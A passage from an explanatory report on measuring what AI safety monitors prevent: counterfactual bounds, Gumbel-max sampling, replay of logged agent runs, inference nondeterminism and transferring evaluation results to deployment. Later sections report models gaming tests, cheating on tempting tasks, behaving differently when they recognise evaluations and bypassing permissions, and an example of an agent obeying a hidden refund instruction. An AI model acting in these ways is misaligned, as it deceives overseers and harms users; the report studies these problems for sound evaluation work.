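The margin condition requires every probability to stay at least a stated distance from 0 and 1 in every kind of session. In the running example, applying a margin of 1 percentage point to the two harm probabilities puts PN between 0.69 and 0.99, and a margin of 2 points puts it between 0.78 and 0.98. A margin of 4 points makes PN exactly 0.96, because the average risk with the monitor on is 4%, so every kind of session must have exactly that risk. The trial rules out any larger margin.

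Much of this gain comes from counting sessions that avoid harm by luck. With a margin of 2 points, the lowest possible prevented share is 7.8%, of which 1.8 points come from sessions in which the monitor doesn't change the risk. The assumption is also implausible for an agent, since correcting a spelling mistake surely doesn't carry a 2% risk of deleting a database. Watson and Beckers tested the margin condition on data about education and income, treating age as a hidden cause. At the true margin of about 0.12, the width of the range for PN fell from 0.34 to 0.07. They call that margin optimistic because adding causes to the list can only move the probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

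Limited confounding is the assumption that, in every kind of session, the probability of each setting stays within a stated distance of its average. Because it concerns how people choose the setting, it helps with deployment logs rather than trials. In the earlier example, operators left the monitor off in 20% of live sessions. The monitor would have averted all the harms that occurred without it (6% of all sessions), but the prevented share could still be anywhere from 6% to 10%.

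Now suppose that, for every kind of session, operators leave the monitor off at most 70% of the time. Then the 6% can be at most 70% of the sessions in which the monitor would make the difference between harm and safety. Those sessions must make up at least 8.6% of all sessions, so the prevented share is between 8.6% and 10%. The lower bound on PS rises from zero to 0.034.

Stochastic monotonicity is the assumption that the monitor never raises the probability of harm in any kind of session. Ordinary monotonicity is stricter because it doesn't allow even an unlucky draw to turn a safe session into a harmful one. In the running example, stochastic monotonicity lowers the upper limit on PN only from 1 to 0.98. PN would reach that limit if 6% of sessions were harmful only without the monitor and the other 94% had a 4.3% risk either way. It would then be almost as high as in World B, even though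 the monitor would make no session more dangerous.

Stochastic monotonicity is more useful when both outcomes are common. In Watson and Beckers's medical example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Together with an observational study, the assumption lowers the largest possible share of patients harmed from 16% to 11.5%. The decision rule with λ = 2 then recommends treatment, which it couldn't do without the assumption.

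### How a sampler links two settings

A language model's probabilities don't specify how the sampler makes its draw. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that the sampling method affects what a given text would have been if the model had been changed, but not predictions of what a changed model will do. Two samplers can produce each token with the same frequency and still give different counterfactual answers.

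A simple sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each option, with each segment's length equal to that option's probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose segment contains that number.

Suppose a session consists of a single choice. With the monitor off, the agent has a 10% chance of running a "delete" command and otherwise runs a harmless "read" command. With the monitor on, "delete" is unavailable, but the agent has a 4% chance of running a "wipe" command that the monitor doesn't recognise. How the agent's choices in one setting match up with its choices in the other depends on the order of the options and on whether both settings use the same random number.

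| Sampler | Prevented | Induced | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, dangerous command listed first | 6% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Same number, commands in alphabetical order | 10% | 4% | 1 |
| New number for each setting | 9.6% | 3.6% | 0.96 |

If the dangerous command is listed first, random numbers below 0.04 lead to harm under both settings, and numbers from 0.04 to 0.10 lead to harm only with the monitor off. If the commands are listed alphabetically, "delete" comes before "read" and "wipe" comes after it, so numbers below 0.10 lead to harm only with the monitor off, and numbers above 0.96 lead to harm only with it on. Changing the order of the list therefore turns World A into World B, even though the sessions differ only in a random number.

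### The Gumbel-max method

In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed a method that doesn't depend on the order of the options. It became the basis for later work on language models. The sampler works as follows:

1. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. It adds separate random noise to each logarithm. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which the sampler can produce by generating a number v between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln v).
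3. It chooses the token with the highest total.

Each token is then sampled with exactly the probability the model gave it. All the randomness is in the noise, so reusing the same noise after changing the prompt or the model gives a definite answer about what the output would have been.

Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. When token probabilities change, the same noise can produce a different token only if the change multiplied that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two tokens, A at 60% and B at 40%. If the probabilities change to 70% and 30%, every draw that produced A still does, and a quarter of the draws that produced B now produce A.

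This avoids the problem of the useless monitor. If the monitor doesn't change the agent's probabilities, the same noise produces the same output, so PN is zero rather than 0.90. If the agent chooses between the same two commands under both settings, one safe and one dangerous, stability has the same effect as monotonicity, and PN in the running example is 0.60.

However, stability applies to tokens rather than to harm. If the dangerous command is "delete" with the monitor off and "wipe" with it on, each command has its own noise. Although only the command's name has changed and the harm rates are the same as before, the Gumbel-max method now gives 9.3% prevented harms, 3.3% induced harms and a PN of 0.93.

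Chatzi and colleagues built the method into the samplers of two openly available models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each token, their program saves the state of the random number generator, which takes far less memory than saving the noise itself. A user can then replace a word in an earlier answer and regenerate the rest with the original noise. In an illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. After the user changes "blue" to "purple", the model continues by calling purple the colour of lavender. With new noise, the model might have continued very differently, for example by thanking the user for asking.

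Many systems exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Chatzi and colleagues show how to include this step in their method, but they warn that the step can violate counterfactual stability.

Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm generates counterfactuals without a record of the sampling noise. Given a finished text, it draws noise at random from the values that would have led the model to write that text, then runs a modified model with this noise. Because many values fit the same text, each run gives one possible counterfactual.

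The researchers used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, an older language model. They had the original model continue 500 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, then regenerated the continuations with the edited model and the same noise. If the edit had been perfectly targeted, nearly all the text should have stayed the same, but the typical edit distance was 10% to 15%. Among 75 sentences about the Louvre, only 54.6% of the regenerated versions placed it in Rome. Comparing new samples from the two models would have isolated these differences less clearly, because samples also vary by chance.

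The choice of Gumbel noise is partly a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But a sampler doesn't have to work this way, and they defend the choice by citing the long use of similar models in research on human decisions.

Later work uses the noise mainly to control style. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) rewrites students' essays to show how a better version might look. It recovers noise that would have led a language model to write the original essay, multiplies it by an adjustable factor and reuses it to generate the new one. A larger factor keeps the new essay closer to the original. Since students wrote the originals, this noise doesn't correspond to any random draw that took place. Being able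 to recover noise from a text is therefore no evidence of how the text was produced.

### Does the sampler's code matter for safety?

The code is part of the system, so an investigator who has the code and the saved random numbers may be able to settle a question that probabilities leave open. Suppose the sampler lists the dangerous command first, and the customer's session with the monitor off used the number 0.07. With the monitor on, only numbers below 0.04 lead to harm, so 0.07 would have led to a safe outcome. For this session, the answer to whether the monitor would have prevented the harm changes from a probability of 0.60 to a definite yes. Anyone with the code can check the calculation, which answers part of Dawid's objection.

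But the answer may have little bearing on safety. If the company rewrites the sampler to list commands alphabetically, the agent's probabilities stay the same, so future customers are as safe as before. Yet the monitor, which previously caused none of the losses that occurred with it on, now causes all of them. A company could choose its sampler to help itself in future lawsuits.

Under the principle Dawid calls Jeffreys's Law, two models should lead to the same conclusions if nobody can distinguish them by observation. The two samplers don't strictly fall under it, because an investigator can distinguish them by reading the code. But they differ only in how the software uses a random number unrelated to the task or the danger.

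The meaning of "the same luck" also becomes less clear as a run gets longer. Chatzi and colleagues reuse noise by position, so the noise for the 50th token of the original run goes to the 50th token of the new one. If the monitor's refusal causes the agent to write one extra token, all the later noise falls on a different part of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that slight differences in wording build up quickly even within 25 tokens. In an agent's run of many thousands of tokens, reusing the noise may be little different from drawing new noise.

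The change in risk is a better basis for assigning responsibility because it doesn't depend on how the sampler links the two settings. The relative risk also sets a lower limit on PN that holds for any sampler, which is 0.60 in the running example. If the monitor lowers the risk of a task from 95% to 2%, PN is at least 0.98, so the choice of sampler can change it by at most about 0.02.

The sampler matters most to a customer who lost data with the monitor on. An investigator can tell this customer that the monitor lowered the risk by 6 percentage points, but the harm rates alone don't show whether the monitor caused the loss. That depends on the order of a list or the reuse of a random number, and a court would need a reason to base liability on either.

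## What does replaying a logged run show?

An investigator can sometimes answer a question about a single session by running that session again with one setting changed. The idea follows Judea Pearl's general procedure for computing a counterfactual, which has three steps:

1. Infer the background noise of the case from what happened (abduction).
2. Change the setting in question and leave everything else alone (action).
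3. Recompute the outcome with the same noise (prediction).

The first step, estimating the unknown factors, is usually the hardest. *scCBGM* (2026) applies the procedure to biological cells. It uses a neural network to estimate a cell's unknown factors from measurements, then changes one property and computes what the cell would have looked like. Nobody can check the estimate against the true values of those factors.

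With software, the developer may be able to store the noise instead of inferring it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that once the state of the random number generator is fixed, a language model's weights, input text, sampling method and numerical environment fully determine its output. A developer who has saved all of these, including the generator's state, can switch the monitor on and rerun the same session. The premise that a session goes through each mechanism only once then no longer holds.

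In a closed test environment, evaluators could count the response types by running each session twice from the same saved state, once with the monitor off and once with it on. Unlike an ordinary trial, the paired runs would distinguish World A, where the monitor never induces harm, from World B, where it does. The counts would still depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers.

### Same noise or new noise?

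Most methods that researchers call replay restore a run to an earlier state, change something, and let the agent continue several times with new random numbers instead of reusing the original noise. This is resampling, and it estimates how often harm follows from the changed state, which is a second-layer quantity. Replay with the original noise shows what this run would have done with the change, which is a third-layer claim.

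Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for experiments that edit a model's internal activations. They separate an edit's effect on the refusal rate from its effect on the response to one particular prompt that the model answered.

Resampling can still reveal a lot about a single session. Suppose a customer lost data with the monitor off. An investigator restores the session to the moment before the monitor would first have acted, then continues it 20 times with the monitor off and 20 times with it on. The data is lost in 18 of the runs with the monitor off and in one with it on. The formula for bounds from a trial applies to this one state, so the probability that the monitor would have prevented the loss is at least 1 − 0.05/0.90, or 0.94, ignoring sampling error. If the loss rates were 50% and 30%, the probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.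 Resampling is most informative when the restored state and the monitor setting almost determine the outcome.

A single rerun is much weaker evidence. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, took 54 runs in which teams of AI agents had completed a web task and repeated each three times with the same configuration. The agents failed in 85 of the 162 repeats. So if an engineer reruns a harmful session with the monitor on and it ends safely, they can't conclude that the monitor prevented the harm.

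### What resampling methods measure

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses resampling to find the step that caused a failure. In its main example, a support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah's program keeps every step before a chosen one as recorded, has the agent decide that step again, and lets the run continue. It does this many times and reports the share of continuations that end badly, with a confidence interval. The program can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier history or swap the model.

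Redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step where redrawing still clearly changes the outcome, and treats the failure as committed after that. A monitor might still help after that step. For example, once the agent has decided on a refund, redrawing the next step will nearly always produce the same refund command, but a monitor could block it.

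Some failures require two mistakes. Shah tested such a case on a synthetic model in which each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, and the outcome is bad only if both do. Redrawing both steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.91. Redrawing either step alone lowers it by 0.70, so adding the two separate effects gives 1.40, more than the reduction from redrawing both. Shah's program uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over the cases where the other step is fixed and where it is redrawn. It assigned 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other. The published validation uses only synthetic models with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the method finds causes in real agents' runs.

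An agent given a second chance may succeed without any help, so a fair comparison has to account for this. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked AI models to repair failed runs by replacing a single action. The runs took place in a simulated retailer's back office, where the same actions always have the same results. Before each test, the researchers re-executed the recorded actions and checked that every observation matched the original byte for byte. The agent then continued five times from the replacement action and, as a placebo, five times from its own original action.

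Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Canale and Soulis kept only failures from which the agent seldom recovered by itself, so this average doesn't describe failures in general. The repair and placebo runs both used new noise, so the comparison measures the effect of a repair from each restored state, not what would have happened in the original run.

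In a second test, which is closer to how a monitor works, a supervising model watches a run and may replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it takes effect. Canale and Soulis included 25 runs that nearly always succeed, so they could also measure damage the supervisor caused. The model that did worst as a live supervisor was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. A model's skill at analysing logged incidents is therefore poor evidence that it would have prevented them.

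Many agents work with live websites, whose state nobody can restore. Luan and colleagues handle this by restarting the agents and intercepting every call to a model or tool. Their program returns the recorded result as long as each request matches the log, and lets the calls go through from a chosen step onwards. This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for a complete rerun. The live part can still differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay with a "too many requests" error.

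### Editing the prompt and asking again

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme that resamples whole responses. The system first collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An investigating model then picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. Another model judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

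In one investigation, the model Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a short function, randomNum(10, 2), returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names seem to have caused most of the errors.

These are second-layer results, but they are strong enough to support a claim about a single response. If the two rates were exact, the probability that renaming the parameters would have prevented a given error would be at least 0.96. With only 30 responses to each prompt, sampling error could lower that minimum to about 0.75.

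Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations, help predict the results of such experiments. They had a second model read a transcript and judge a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. None of the three tools improved the predictions over reading the transcript alone. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, but its output included an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims.

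This matters for safety reports that use such tools to explain why a model misbehaved. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive until someone tests them by intervention. Most of CHIVE's cases involve simple behaviour, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might do better on more sophisticated behaviour.

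### Does a restored snapshot continue the same run?

An investigator may try to reuse the original noise and fail without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) demonstrated this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a fixed program instead of a language model to solve tasks in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for agents in which tool calls can fail at random. They saved snapshots in 24 different states, restored them, and compared each restored run with the live run that had carried on.

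The snapshots had passed a demanding check. With random tool failures switched off, the researchers restored five copies of each snapshot and compared their hashes, which are short codes computed from all the saved data. The copies matched in every state they tried. When the researchers deliberately changed a single field in a snapshot, the check caught it all 45 times. But comparing hashes can't show that a snapshot left something out.

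Next, they made tool calls fail 5% or 20% of the time and gave every process the same seed as the corresponding live run. A seed is the number a random number generator starts its sequence from.

| How the researchers recreated the run | States that diverged, 5% failures | States that diverged, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ran everything again from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Rebuilt the state by replaying the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
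| Restored the snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot and the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots didn't record the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. If a live run had used 40 numbers, for example, its next tool call would use the 41st, while the restored run would start again from the first. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, every divergence disappeared.

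Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have exposed the error. Five copies that started with the same seed agreed in all 24 states because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. The copies disagreed only when they had no seed, in 17 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher one. Comparing final grades would also have missed the error, because the program retried failed calls until they worked and always got the same grade as the live run.

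The restored runs diverged from the live runs about as often as runs with independent noise would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that independent noise would cause divergence in about 45% and 84% of states, and they observed 38% and 83%. An investigator who relied on these snapshots would have thought they were replaying a run when they were in effect resampling it.

The researchers propose that anyone who publishes a replay result should include a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separately executed reference run. For claims about one run, the restored and reference runs should agree step by step. For resampling, restored and live runs need only produce similar rates of the outcome, within a margin chosen beforehand. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Shah's. Their own experiment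 doesn't show how much a lost position in the random stream would change the behaviour of an agent built on a language model, and a different kind of snapshot might omit something else.

### What should a replay match?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show that whether a replay appears to succeed depends on what the investigator compares. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of a GPT-4o agent working in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for tasks such as messaging, payments and music, and reran the agent's recorded code without calling the model. They replayed each run twice with the random seed set once at the start and twice with it reset before every interaction, for a total of 284 replays.

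| What had to match the original run | Matches, seed set at the start | Matches, seed reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Ignoring differences in printed output shrinks the gap in the top row from 26 runs to 4. Most of these differences were in the expiry times of login tokens, which are temporary codes that prove a user has logged in. An investigator who only wants to reproduce the database could ignore them, but they might change how a live agent would continue, because the agent reads the output. The four remaining runs ended with different data in the simulated phone, even though they received the same test results.

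In one run, both methods passed all the checks and left identical database contents, but the two replays behaved differently afterwards. When Liu and Lu gave both the same command to send a password reset code, they printed the same response but stored different codes because their random number generators were in different states. Setting the generators to the same state removed the difference.

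Login tokens from the same run had a more practical effect, because they changed whether a command succeeded. The original run and one replay used a single token, while the other replay used 20. After a logout, the single token stopped working, and the music app rejected a command to create a playlist. In the replay with 20 tokens, logging out cancelled only the latest one, so the same command succeeded with an earlier token. An investigator who tested a monitor from the 20-token state might credit it with stopping an action that the app would have rejected in the original run's state.

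These experiments cover one old version of AppWorld and were not designed to estimate how common such errors are. They show that a replay has to reproduce whatever the next steps depend on, which may include data that no earlier output revealed.

### Why do hosted models give different answers?

An exact replay also needs the model to repeat its calculations. Many developers set the temperature to 0 so that the model always chooses the most probable token instead of sampling. Hosted models can still answer the same prompt differently.

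Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, the tiny difference that results can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then diverge. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

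Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparable responses matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 responses matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the host may have ignored the seed, but an investigator can't assume that a hosted model will return the same response when a request is repeated.

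Engineers can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program with a deterministic mode, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers can also fix the size and shape of the calculations. *CoRun* (2026) reports that this method processes 15% to 324% more text in the same time than making every calculation independent of the batch. In tests for *BlockLock* (2026), repeated outputs agreed 53% of the time with standard batching and 100% of the time with fixed shapes. Some outputs varied even when the server handled one request at a time, until the researchers disabled certain calculation routines.

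Outputs can also vary with the type and number of chips, even with the same weights, prompt and software, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies no evaluated fix comparable to those for text.

If a replay doesn't reproduce the logged text, investigators shouldn't append its continuation to the original log. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulation that a network error interrupted. When the researchers reran it with the same seeds, the part before the error differed from the original, so they replaced the whole run.

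Investigators can avoid some of the problem by reusing the recorded responses up to the point of the change, as Luan and colleagues do. The model then generates only the rest. But unless it can reproduce its original calculations and noise, the rest is a resample.

### Where replay stops

Developers can rerun their own software, but not a customer, a market or another company's live service. A replay can use a customer's recorded messages until it departs from the log. After that, the agent may say something the customer never saw, and the log contains no reply to it. A language model could play the customer, but the result would then be about the simulated customer rather than the real one.

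Actions with lasting effects cause a similar problem. Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a recorded message confirming that an agent created a file doesn't create the file on the live system. Later steps that need the file will fail. The investigator has to either restore the external system as well or repeat the action safely in a copy of it.

Suppose the monitor in the running example stops flagged sessions before the agent writes its answer, a script for the customer to run. Without the monitor, 80% of flagged sessions would produce a harmful script, and customers would run 75% of those scripts and lose data. Multiplying these two rates gives the 60% harm rate for flagged sessions with the monitor off.

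An investigator's judgment about whether one blocked session would have ended in harm depends on what they can find out about the script.

| Evidence about the blocked session | Probability of harm without the monitor |
|---|---|
| The monitor flagged it | 60% |
| Resampling produces a harmful script nine times in ten | about 68% |
| Replay with the same noise produces a harmful script | 75% |
| Replay with the same noise produces a harmless script | 0% |

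A perfect replay can rule out harm, but it can't raise the probability of harm above 75%, because it doesn't show whether this customer would have run the script. Repeating the replay doesn't change this, but information about the customer might. For example, if the customer's company reviews every script and similar companies run only 20% of harmful ones, the probability would be 20%. That figure is still a rate among similar customers.

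The table also leaves out how the blocked session ended. Suppose the investigator knows that it ended safely, and that even with the monitor on, 10% of sessions end in harm when the agent would otherwise have written a harmful script. The probability that this session would have ended in harm without the monitor is then between 72% and 83%. The replay shows what the agent would have written, but it doesn't establish the joint distribution of the same customer's responses to a block and to a script.

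### What must a log store?

The requirements for replay depend on whether investigators want to repeat a run exactly or only resample from it. Luan and colleagues' recordings include the task, the starting state, the configuration, every exchange with a model or tool, and the order of events. The experiments with snapshots and hosted models add several items to this list.

| What to store | For exact replay | For resampling |
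|---|---|---|
| Everything the model received and wrote at each step, including hidden instructions and tool descriptions | Needed | Needed |
| The exact version of the model and its sampling settings | Needed | Needed |
| The code and settings of the agent software and the monitor, including thresholds | Needed | Needed |
| Every tool request and result, with its time and place in the order of events | Needed | Needed up to the restored state |
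| Files, databases, login tokens and relevant data held only in memory | Needed | Needed |
| The seed and current position of every random stream, including those used by tools | Needed | Not needed if new draws follow the same probabilities |
| Chip type and number, numerical precision, software versions and batch sizes | Needed unless the calculations don't depend on them | Useful for checking whether they change the rates |
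| A comparison of restored runs with a separate reference run | Must match step by step | Must show similar rates of the outcome |

A model's public name may not identify its version. Luan and colleagues recorded the model name they requested from a hosted service but had no confirmation of which version the service ran. A company investigating an incident months later may find that the name now refers to a different model, or that the service has withdrawn the original.

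Developers also have to decide before an incident what to save, because they can't recover a login token or the state of a random number generator from a transcript. If they saved a snapshot before each irreversible action, investigators could restart from it and test whether a monitor could have prevented the action. Investigators who have only the prompt and access to the same model can still edit the prompt, collect new responses and measure how often the behaviour returns.

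## When does a result from an evaluation hold for the deployed system?

The trial in the running example shows that the monitor lowered the harm rate by 6 percentage points in the trial's own sessions. A company releasing the product wants to know what the monitor will do for other users, in later months, on tasks nobody chose for a test. Randomisation doesn't answer that question, because it makes the trial's two groups comparable with each other but not with later sessions.

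*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a standard sentence for reporting results. For the monitor, it might read: "In coding tasks sampled in March, assigning the monitor lowered the rate of data loss by 6 points, compared with no monitor, over four weeks; generalisation beyond such tasks requires additional evidence." Almost every phrase names something that could differ in deployment. The guidelines were written for trials that vary people's access to AI, but the sentence suits a safeguard just as well. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

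### What can change after the trial

The system itself may change. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how much AI helps people perform tasks. One was planning a cybersecurity study with a model that could run code and install software. The model then began refusing more requests, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result comes from a system that changed during the study. If the update reaches the groups at different times, the comparison is unfair as well.

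The guidelines recommend fixing the model version during a trial. This keeps the trial consistent, but its result may not predict how the product will behave if the company later updates it. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models during the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. The trial's co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat for every model. This schedule would be enough only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release.

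Users and their requests may also differ between an evaluation and deployment. Researchers can't recruit the people who would misuse a model, so they study students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test. A trial of a monitor has the same limitation if its testers try only a few kinds of dangerous command.

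Interference can make a trial's result too small or too large. Suppose that, if nobody shared answers, 10% of a chatbot's users would do harm with a filter off and 4% with it on. In a trial, a third of the users whom the filter stops get the answer from someone whose filter is off. Harm in the filtered group rises to 6%, so the trial shows a reduction of 4 points. If the company then filters everyone, users can no longer get the answer from an unfiltered user, and the reduction is 6 points. But if half of the stopped users did the same harm with another company's model, the real reduction would be 3 points, though the company's own log would still show 6.

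People who run trials try to limit such leaks by keeping the groups apart, handing out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end to participants who admit to breaking the rules. A company testing a monitor could randomise by customer instead of by session, so that people who share a workspace all have the same setting. Leaks are harder to prevent in long, realistic studies, and Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between preventing them and making the study resemble real use.

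Short studies also miss how people adapt to a model over time. Users who meet a refusal may learn to rephrase the request, and a four-week trial can't show how many will have learned to do so by the sixth month. One interviewee expected that novices who gained little from a model at first might succeed with it after spending six months learning about such tools. A METR author adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful, and doesn't know whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects in biology.

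### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can change its behaviour because it detects that it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

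Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' tests. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judging model found signs in Mythos's internal activations that Mythos regarded the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card doesn't show how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. The 43% figure also depends on a causal claim based on reading activations, and Karvonen and colleagues found that such readings didn't help to predict the results of experiments.

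*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports more direct evidence from an experiment. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

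This experiment measures how telling a model about a test changes its behaviour, but evaluators need to know how the model behaves when there is no test. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line, so its cheating rate in real use could be above 34%. It cheated on almost none of the other tasks in peralice's benchmark of temptations, yet it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A low cheating rate in recognisable traps is therefore weak evidence of how often a model cheats on other work.

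Evaluation awareness can distort a safeguard's estimated benefit as well as the harm rates. Suppose the agent in the running example recognises the test in half of the trial's sessions.

| Sessions | Harm, monitor off | Harm, monitor on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recognises the test | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Agent doesn't recognise it | 18% | 7% | 11 points |
| All | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

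If live sessions are like those in the second row, the trial understates both the danger of the agent and the value of the monitor. But evaluators can't simply discard the first row, because the agent may recognise certain kinds of task more easily, and the remaining sessions could then be an unusual mix. A block may also alert the agent to the test, so evaluators would have to establish whether the agent had recognised the test before the monitor first acted.

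### Reweighting the results

If only the mix of sessions differs, evaluators can correct for it. They take the effect in each group of sessions from the trial, take each group's share from the deployment log, and add up the products. In the trial, the monitor flagged 12% of sessions and lowered their harm rate by 50 points, and it had no effect on the rest. If it flags only 3% of live sessions, its net effect is

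0.03 × 50 + 0.97 × 0 = 1.5 points.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 12% | 3% |
| Harm rate, monitor off | 10% | 4.9% |
| Harm rate, monitor on | 4% | 3.4% |
| Net reduction | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| Reduction as a share of harm | 60% | 31% |

The change also weakens claims about past harms, because PN is at least 0.60 in the evaluation but might be as low as 0.31 in deployment. If the monitor affects only flagged sessions, PN in deployment is between 0.31 and 0.37. A customer who lost data in deployment with the monitor off, and whose session has no recorded flag, could no longer argue that the monitor would probably have prevented the loss.

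Reweighting requires that sessions of the same kind have the same average outcomes in testing and deployment. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) explains that this rules out any unrecorded characteristic that affects the outcome and is more common in one setting than the other. The intervention and the way of measuring harm must also match. If a smaller share of live sessions is flagged, live tasks may be safer, or live users may be disguising dangerous commands. In the second case, unflagged live sessions are more dangerous than unflagged test sessions, and the calculation above is wrong.

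The evaluation must also include every kind of session that occurs in deployment. Suppose 1% of live sessions involve payment systems, which the test environment lacks. The monitor could prevent harm in all of those sessions or cause it in all of them, so its overall effect could be from about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

If every evaluation session runs in a sandbox and no live session does, reweighting the evaluation results can't remove the sandbox's effect. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) gives a similar example, in which analysts applying trial results from teaching hospitals to community clinics can't adjust for the type of hospital because the trial included only one type. Analysts of evaluation logs have to assume that the sandbox makes no difference once they have accounted for everything else. A model that behaves differently when it detects a sandbox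 violates that assumption.

Running evaluations under several sets of conditions helps but is seldom enough. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study trials of small loans in seven countries and try to predict the effect in each country from the other six. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differ between countries. For Bosnia, the other six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for local conditions. Recruiting more households in those six countries would not add a comparison.

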